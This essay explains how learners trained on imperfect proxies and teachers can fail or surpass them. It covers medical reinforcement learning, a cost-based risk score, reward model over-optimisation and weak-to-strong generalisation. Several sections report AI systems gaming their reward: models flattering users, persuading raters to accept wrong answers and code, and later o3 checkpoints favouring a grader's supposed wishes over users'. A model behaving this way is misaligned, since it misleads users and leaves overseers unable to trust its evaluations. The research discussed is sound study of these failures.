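Lu and colleagues trained the same program on data from 7,956 patients with different rewards. One reward was the hourly fall in estimated risk. The others were longer-term and combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, in various proportions. Each is a reasonable description of a good result, but the longer-term rewards led the program to recommend high doses of fluid more often. With one of them, it recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. The policies trained on longer-term rewards also varied more when Lu and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points.

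The weights in a reward matter as well as its components. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) studied ventilator settings for patients with covid-19. The reward had an interim part, for how well the lungs exchanged gases, and a final part, for death, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. The researchers tried six weightings of the two parts and produced 138,240 policies in all. Of these, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those no longer did when the researchers rescored them with the other weightings.

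They argue that a policy is safer to use if it scores well under every weighting. That seems right, but all six versions of the test use the same components. If doctors care about something that none of these components measures, a policy can pass all six and still neglect it.

Xu and colleagues compared three kinds of reward in sepsis, ventilation and dialysis: survival alone, step-by-step improvement alone, and a mixture of the two. They found that the step-by-step rewards matched actual deaths poorly. The mixtures did well on survival but badly on a measure of efficient treatment. Xu and colleagues think the policies were collecting "stability bonuses" by keeping patients in a safe state without helping them recover. Suppose a program earns 1 point for every hour a patient's readings are in the safe range. It earns 24 points if the patient goes home after a day and 48 if the patient stays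 for two.

Their own reward avoids this by scoring changes in health:

reward = γ × (health score afterwards) − (health score before) − (cost of the treatment).

A patient who stays stable earns the program no reward, and a decline followed by an equal recovery roughly cancels out. The health score counts for less over time, which encourages early recovery, and the penalty term discourages heavy doses. Policies trained on the hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses.

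Xu and colleagues then estimated from past records how well each policy would do. For sepsis, the doctors' decisions scored −54.5, survival alone −45.3, step-by-step improvement −13.1 and the new reward −12.4. However, all four were scored with another reward function, written by a language model, which may simply resemble the step-by-step rewards more than it resembles survival. Researchers end up judging one proxy by another because they cannot try each reward on patients.

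### Health spending as a measure of illness

A proxy can also do harm when software only makes predictions. American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients with complex needs to invite into programmes that give extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example. The software was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

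Sick people tend to cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also cite an industry estimate that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

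The usual accuracy tests would not have caught the problem, because they compare predictions with the proxy, in this case cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing risk scores with direct signs of illness.

Giving a model more information can make its decisions worse when it is trained on a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to this case and argues that developers should leave some information out. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are sicker than average but seldom see a doctor. Adding distance to the model will improve its predictions of cost but push people who need help further down the list.

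### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026), Tan, Chan and colleagues tried to get closer to what doctors care about by learning from the summaries they write when patients leave hospital. Two patients may both survive, one in good health and the other permanently dependent on dialysis. A reward for survival is the same for both, but their summaries record the difference.

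Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. Their method borrows the comparison step from RLHF:

1. A language model reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a sudden death that might have been avoidable, 2 a death after a long decline, 3 survival in very poor condition, 4 partial recovery and 5 good recovery.
2. The model also gives a relevance score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the summary describes the treatment of sepsis in detail.
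3. The program pairs stays with different scores and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. A network learns a reward for each combination of patient state and treatment. Added up over a stay, the rewards have to put the preferred stay ahead, and by a wider margin when the scores are further apart.

Each pair's weight is the gap between the two stays' scores multiplied by the relevance scores of both summaries. If both summaries have a relevance of 0.9, stay scores of 5 and 2 give a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, while scores of 5 and 4 give 0.81.

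Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.91 and 0.92). The model and the clinicians all used the same scoring guide, so their agreement shows that the model applied the guide much as a doctor would, but not that the guide captures everything doctors value.

To test the reward, Tan and colleagues trained one policy on it and others on common alternatives, including NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. They measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from each policy's recommendations. If a policy is good, patients whose treatment was further from its recommendations should do worse. The table gives the change in outcome associated with treatment one standard deviation further from the policy, after adjusting for age and how sick the patient was at the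 start.

| Policy trained on | Days alive without organ support, out of the first 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Log-odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | +0.48 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | +0.50 |
| Survival alone | −0.62 | +5.1 | +0.50 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +0.31 |
| Nothing (random recommendations) | +0.21 | −4.2 | −0.01 |

The policy trained on summaries did about as well as the survival-based policies on mortality and better on recovery. The same was true in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the differences were smaller.

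The bottom row is a reason for caution because patients whose treatment was further from random recommendations got over shock about four hours sooner. Random recommendations contain no medical knowledge, so that difference must reflect which patients received which doses. Some of the 7.8 hours may have the same explanation. Patients who get worse after the first day receive more drugs and recover more slowly, so any policy that favours light treatment will look good by this measure. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show cause and effect.

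The summaries also have gaps. Tan and colleagues mention that notes vary in quality, that documentation habits may bias the scores, and that keeping only stays with a suitable summary may favour well-documented cases. Each admission has only one summary, so the program has to infer which of up to 18 decisions mattered. The doctor who writes the summary already knows the outcome, and may describe the same decision differently after a death than after a recovery. The summary also leaves out anything that happens after the patient leaves.

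The scoring guide also takes little account of patients' own wishes. It strongly favours a 3 for patients who leave for a hospice or decline further escalation of treatment, though this may have been exactly what some of them wanted.

### Two proxies in a row

RLHF relies on two stand-ins, and either can fail. The reward model stands in for the annotators' judgement, and their judgement stands in for the quality of the answer.

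Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the first in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The study would have needed a huge number of human ratings, so they used one large reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model to give answers that a small model scored highly. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation, in which a policy improves on the proxy but gets worse on the measure that the proxy was meant to predict.

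The simplest way to push is best-of-n, which means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The first term in the bracket represents real improvement, and the second represents the growing cost of the reward model's errors. The gain is highest when d = a/(2b).

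With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.81 with 10,000, slightly less than with 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similarly shaped curve, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The usual penalty on distance from the starting model worked no better than stopping training earlier.

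Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same problem in DPO, where quality rose and then fell even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and accepted an answer only if all of them scored it well. In their experiments, this nearly removed the decline for best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, because reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If every model overrates long answers, for example, combining their scores doesn't correct the error.

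These experiments concern only the first stand-in. A perfect reward model would still learn to predict approval, including approval that the answer didn't deserve.

### Flattery and persuasion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined about 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that whether an answer matched the user's existing views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions from users with a mistaken belief. It scored an answer that agreed with the mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included a helpful explanation, but for the most convincing misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher nearly half the time.

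People also seem to like flattery when the subject is their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding the flattery that did this harm.

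Raters who want the truth can still be misled. Wen and colleagues found that their raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, although the model had not become better at the tasks. On reading questions, it invented or selected evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. On programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests a rater was likely to run, and raters' rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The model learned to do this without being trained to deceive, because convincing answers received higher scores.

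In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As in the covid-19 study, changing the weights on a mixture of reasonable rewards changed the policy.

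OpenAI's tests before the release relied on similar proxies. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is trying to help its users or please its grader, because both aims usually lead to the same answer. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader's supposed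 preference more. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how a released model would behave, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim at the grade itself.

### Fixed records and live feedback

A program that learns from existing hospital records cannot add to them. If 1% of the records make a bad treatment look good, that share is still 1% after training. In RLHF, the model writes the answers that people or a reward model will judge. Training favours whatever scores well, including answers whose flaws the judges miss, so such answers can become more common.

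Suppose that 1% of a model's answers fool the rater into giving a top score, and that no honest answer scores as high. A rater who makes so few mistakes would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen answers. But if the model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the top-rated one, the chance of keeping one that fools the rater is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 answers, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning also makes the model more likely to write such answers in the future.

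A policy trained on fixed records can also exploit errors, but the errors are in its own estimates. Suppose that 20% of patients die whatever dose they get. A combination of doses that doctors used 25 times should show about five deaths, but there is a 10% chance that it shows two or fewer. If there are ten such rare combinations, the chance that at least one of them shows two or fewer deaths is about 64%. The policy will then recommend a combination that looks safer only because it was used so few times.

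Lu and colleagues saw something similar in sepsis treatment, where their programs recommended clearly harmful actions that doctors rarely took. For patients with low SOFA scores, the programs were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, they seldom recommended the high doses that doctors commonly used. Lu and colleagues suspect that the programs were extrapolating beyond the decisions in the data.

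Researchers in both fields respond by keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour. Tan and colleagues used a training method that penalises treatments that rarely appear in the records. Roggeveen and colleagues let their program change each ventilator setting by only one step at a time. The distance penalty in RLHF constrains chat models in a similar way.

More data helps with one kind of error more than the other. If doctors had used a rare combination 2,500 times instead of 25, the margin of error on its death rate would be ten times smaller, and a useless treatment would seldom look like a good one, though trials on patients would be a stronger test. More ratings from the same annotators would make the reward model better at predicting what they approve of, including answers that fool them. To find the answers that fool annotators, a developer has to check them in some other way, such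 as by running the code on harder tests than a rater would think to try.

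## Can a learner that only imitates its teachers outperform them?

A learner that only imitates its teachers can outperform them by being more consistent. A psychologist who reads the same file on two different days may rate it differently, while a formula that predicts the psychologist's ratings gives the same answer every time. If the psychologist's general approach is sound and the variation is random, the formula will be more accurate than the psychologist.

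### Formulas that beat the psychologists they copied

Goldberg (1970) tested this idea in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He had in mind people such as psychologists at a suicide prevention centre, who seldom learn whether their predictions came true and so can't supply the outcomes usually needed to fit a formula.

To check the method, he needed a task with known answers. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as anxiety.

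For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the resulting formulas each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

On average, the psychologists scored 0.28 and the formulas that imitated them scored 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas outperformed the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the psychologists had a sizeable advantage at only one.

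### Where the gain comes from

Goldberg explained the result with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores.
- G is the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the best one.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the judge's actual ratings. Random variation lowers it.
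- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the judge has noticed a telling combination of scores.

For the typical psychologist, Re was 0.46, G was 0.68, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part is therefore 0.24 and the second 0.05, for a total of 0.29. The observed figure was 0.28, which differs slightly because the inputs are rounded averages. A formula applies its weights consistently, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. Replacing the psychologist with the formula regains the 0.07 lost to inconsistency but gives up the 0.05 that came from patterns a weighted sum can't capture.

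Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient and fitted a formula to the averages.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the formula | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging helped more than modelling, and modelling the average brought no further gain. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the random variation, so the formula could recover only about 0.04, while it still lost 0.05. The drawback of averaging is that all 29 people have to rate every patient, whereas a formula can rate patients without the psychologist it models. Neither method came close to the 0.46 that was possible with weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves.

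In other studies too, formulas have usually outperformed the people they imitate, though the size of the gain varies. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that formulas that imitated judges improved the correlation by 0.07 on average. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but there was no clear evidence that the gain depends on expertise. For the 14 medical tasks the average gain was zero, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.12. The largest medical study, in which 123 doctors judged the circulation of intensive-care patients, found a gain of 0.05. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the tasks raised the overall gain to 0.23, so its true size is uncertain.

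### How much did the psychologists' weights matter?

Goldberg thought the formulas worked because they kept a judge's sound strategy and removed the inconsistency. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared them with formulas that were not based on any judge's strategy. He and Bernard Corrigan put the scores on a common scale and chose the weights at random, fixing only their direction so that a score associated with psychosis always counted towards it. They also tried weighting every score equally.

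| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
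| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat imitation in all five tasks, and random weights came close to imitation or beat it in four. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums tend to give similar results. For two unrelated measurements x and y, for example, the sums x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80. Similarly, in the ventilator study described earlier, equal weights matched the doctors' actions almost as often as the inferred weights did.

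Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and whether it predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors recorded particular features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but the features did once the researcher fitted weights to survival times. Imitating the doctors' ratings could not have recovered those weights, because the ratings didn't contain them. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the gain from imitating the doctors in this study as −0.01.

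### A vote among chess players

Modern AI systems can outperform their teachers in the same way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small neural networks of the type used in chatbots on games from the chess site Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

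Such a network estimates the probability that a player would make each possible move. A setting called temperature (τ) controls how it chooses a move from those probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each move with its estimated probability. At other temperatures, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperatures near zero, the network almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

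The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a network that reproduces its teachers' choices at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the network in effect takes a vote among its teachers by usually choosing the option they favor most.

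To see why a vote helps, suppose three doctors treat three equally common kinds of patient. Each doctor always mistreats a different kind and treats the other two correctly. Every doctor is then right two-thirds of the time, and so is a learner that copies one of them at random for each patient. A learner that follows the majority is always right, because two of the three doctors treat each kind correctly. But if all three doctors mistreat the same kind, the majority is right only two-thirds of the time.

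A weak chess player may make sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder, but other players usually blunder in different positions. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised how often the network chose a strong chess program's top-ranked move, from 23% to 30%.

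The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' mistakes were too alike. In common positions, this group's moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but random slips may not account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. This explanation fits their theory, although the network may also have been limited by its small size and by playing without seeing the board. They also caution that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

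### Giving every patient the most common treatment

The medical equivalent of a low temperature is to give each patient the treatment that most doctors would choose. Matsson, Litman and colleagues tried this for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025). They used decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, to group patients who tended to receive similar treatment. Their policy then recommended each group's most common treatment.

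They estimated the results from past records by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy. For arthritis, the policy lowered a standard measure of disease activity by an estimated 1.8 points per stage of treatment, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. For sepsis, it raised estimated survival from about 86% to 87%.

The sepsis result is weak evidence. So few patients received the most common treatment at every step that the estimate was only as precise as one based on about 64 patients. A policy of choosing treatments at random appeared to do best by the same method, but that estimate was only as precise as one based on fewer than two patients. Both results would also be too favourable if doctors reserved unusual treatments for patients who were sicker in ways nobody recorded.

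### Three ways to surpass every teacher

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform all the people it imitates. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so the language models could not already know the facts.

The first is skill denoising, the vote described above. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave a random wrong answer to everything else. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The right answer to a typical question had about 20 votes out of 100, but the other 80 were scattered over many wrong answers.

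The second is skill selection, which works even if most people share the same misconception, as long as those who know better write about the subject more often. Suppose 90 general doctors treat a rare heart condition wrongly and 10 heart specialists treat it correctly. If each general doctor sees one such patient and each specialist sees 20, the records contain 90 examples of incorrect treatment and 200 of correct treatment. A learner that follows the most common treatment will choose the specialists' treatment. In the experiments, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

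The third is skill generalisation, in which the model combines facts that are split among experts. One expert might know where an invented person was born, and another the language spoken there. When asked for the language of the person's birthplace, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. The experts in this test wrote nothing false, so the model's task was easier in that respect than learning from real people.

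All three methods depend on differences among the teachers. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering skills that no teacher has.

### The errors that remain

Suppose that every doctor gives 1 unit too little of a drug on average, and that individual doses also vary randomly around that average by about 2 units (the standard deviation). If a learner averages the doses of n doctors who vary independently,

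typical error = √(1² + 2²/n).

The error is 2.2 units with one doctor and 1.07 with 29. It never falls below 1, however many doctors there are, because adding doctors does not reduce the mistake they all share.

Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about some of the information, a formula that simulates them will weight it wrongly too. The Dawid–Skene method gives more reliable teachers more weight, but this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

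The same cause can produce random errors or shared ones. Goldberg mentions fatigue as a reason for random variation, but if every annotator works a long shift, and tired people tend to prefer the answer that is quicker to read, fatigue will push all their ratings in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn this shift as if it were a real preference. For example, if tiredness raises the share of annotators who choose the shorter of two equally good answers from 50% to 60%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

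### Which of doctors' errors are shared?

Mistakes like forgetting a routine drug or misreading a chart are probably close to random, because other doctors are unlikely to make them with the same patient. Differences in dosing habits may also partly cancel out. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) trained a model to predict sepsis patients' treatment from their condition, and found fluid doses much harder to predict than vasopressor doses. One explanation it offers is that the amount of fluid depends more on the individual doctor.

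But some of that variation may be good judgement based on something the records leave out. In the earlier example of unrecorded blood pressure, a learner that follows the majority would do worse than its teachers, because it would treat as random error the part of their judgement that mattered most for a quarter of the patients.

Doctors share the errors that come from their training, their guidelines and the limits of medical knowledge. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes a hypothetical community whose doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins based only on cholesterol levels. A learner that imitates them ignores whether patients later have heart trouble. Unequal access to care is also a shared problem, and pooling more spending records like those described earlier would only reproduce it more precisely.

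### Which of annotators' errors are shared?

Like Goldberg's formulas, the reward model in RLHF predicts its teachers' judgements and applies them consistently, so it can remove some of their random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of the training labels with random ones and found that the reward model did nearly as well as one trained on the original labels. The model also tolerated consistently miscalibrated ratings, so not every systematic error does harm, but those that favour one kind of answer over another can.

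*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that the usual accuracy test can hide the damage done by wrong labels. When Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% of comparisons, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. But the average gap between its rewards for good and bad answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, the gap halved at 33%. Wu also tested a systematic error by swapping the labels on every one of the 30% of comparisons that were the closest calls. This changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% changed by swapping half of all labels at random.

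Annotators' choices may also be easy to disturb. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and justify their choices, but sometimes swapped in the answer they had rejected before they gave their reasons. They missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just turned down.

The best-known errors that annotators share are preferring long answers and preferring answers that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of people's choices in two large datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Some longer answers are better, so not all of that preference is error. But majority voting, which removed the chess players' blunders, can make a shared error worse. If 57% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, a learner that always sides with the majority will choose it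 100% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how this happens with flattery. To a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than answers that don't. They derive a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training, while changing the resulting policy as little as possible.

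A reward model can learn a bias its teachers do not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with preference models on pairs of answers that differed in features such as length and style. On average, people slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but the models favoured them (+0.36) and disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time. The study found that such features were unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data, so a model could mistake a feature that merely accompanied good answers for the reason people liked them.

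## How can a system go beyond its teachers' judgement, and how would anyone know?

To correct a mistake that all its teachers share, a learner needs information that their choices don't contain. Some researchers infer the teachers' goal and have the learner pursue it harder than the teachers did. Others rely on what a strong model already knows, or let the learner see what happened to each patient afterwards.

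Learning from outcomes has had the most revealing test. In 2025, a program trained on hospital records advised giving a drug for septic shock earlier than most doctors do, but a randomised trial of earlier treatment found no benefit in 2026.

### Pursuing a goal further than the teachers did

Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, ranked recordings of partly trained programs playing Atari games. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a network to give the better recording in each pair a higher total reward. They then trained another program to maximise that reward, and its game score was often more than twice that of the best recording.

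Suppose hospital records show patients spending six, five or four days on a ventilator, and a senior doctor ranks the shorter times as better. A learner that imitates all the records will aim for about five days, and one that imitates only the best will aim for four. A learner that infers "fewer days are better" will try three days, then two. That is an improvement if patients recover sooner than their doctors realise. But the ranking doesn't show where the benefit stops, so the inferred reward also favours taking the tube out on the first day. In a video game, the final score shows whether the extrapolation worked.

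Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, applied the idea to chatbots. They show that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model to cover the whole range of answers its teachers gave. Their alternative trains a network to tell good examples from poor ones and turns its verdict into a reward:

reward = ln D − ln(1 − D),

where D is the estimated probability that an answer belongs with the good examples. An answer that the network cannot place (D = 0.5) gets 0, and one with D = 0.75 gets 1.1.

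Sun and van der Schaar take both the good and the poor examples from the same model, using answers it wrote before fine-tuning as the poor ones and answers it wrote afterwards as the good ones. The difference between the two sets gives a direction of improvement, which the model can follow beyond the point where fine-tuning left it. They don't use the demonstrations as the good examples because these may come from human experts or a stronger model, whose writing differs from the trained model's in ways unrelated to quality. The network could distinguish the demonstrations by a favourite phrase, and the model could then earn reward by repeating it.

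Sun and van der Schaar assume that demonstrations are high-quality and mention prescriptions in patients' records as a possible source. If those prescriptions share a mistake, fine-tuning moves the model towards it and extrapolation may carry the model further.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A large language model has read far more than any annotator. Its developers may therefore need only to show it which task they want done, even if some of their examples are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model playing the part of the fallible human:

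1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.
4. Work out how much of the gap the weak labels closed.

The measure in step 4 is called performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

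If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60%, so its PGR would be 0%.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed about as well as a model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Its training included an extra term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers when they conflict with the labels. With this term, performance gap recovered (PGR) reached nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was widest. Without it, the student was more likely to learn the teacher's mistakes.

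Predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer was much harder. Plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The answer key for this task consisted of human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would have shown only that the student could predict annotators' choices, including any errors they all make. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because the future model's training text is full of human mistakes.

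### Learning from what happened to the patients

A program trained on a few thousand hospital stays has no such background knowledge, but its data include who lived and who died. This matters for septic shock, in which an infection leads to dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor. If that isn't enough, they may add a second, vasopressin, but guidelines give no firm evidence on when to add it. The median norepinephrine dose at which doctors added vasopressin was 0.6 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min) at one group of hospitals in Pennsylvania and 0.14 at a group in California.

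In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. Their program learned from the data of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to five days, it received a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, and chose whether to start the drug. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, the SOFA score of organ failure and the norepinephrine dose.

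Such a program can in principle correct a majority. If most doctors start the drug late but the few who start early lose fewer patients, it can learn to start early, whereas consensus pruning would remove the early starters from the data. It still depends on differences between doctors, because the records contain no outcomes for a treatment that nobody tried.

The researchers then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 other patients at 227 hospitals.

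| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

All figures except those in the first row are medians. Care that matched the rule was associated with 19% lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

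Doctors interpreted this differently. A commentator in CHEST Physician said it "does tell us that outcomes are better" with earlier vasopressin, and a review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cited it among the evidence for starting at lower doses. Lesnick, in a summary for clinicians, called it interesting but not practice-changing. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to judging such studies, describes the benefit as suspiciously large. It notes that when researchers pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was only 5% lower, and the margin of error included no effect.

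### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

No doctor had used the OVISS rule, so the researchers had to estimate its results from patients treated in other ways. This is off-policy evaluation. A common method is importance sampling, which Matsson and colleagues used for arthritis and sepsis. It gives each patient a weight:

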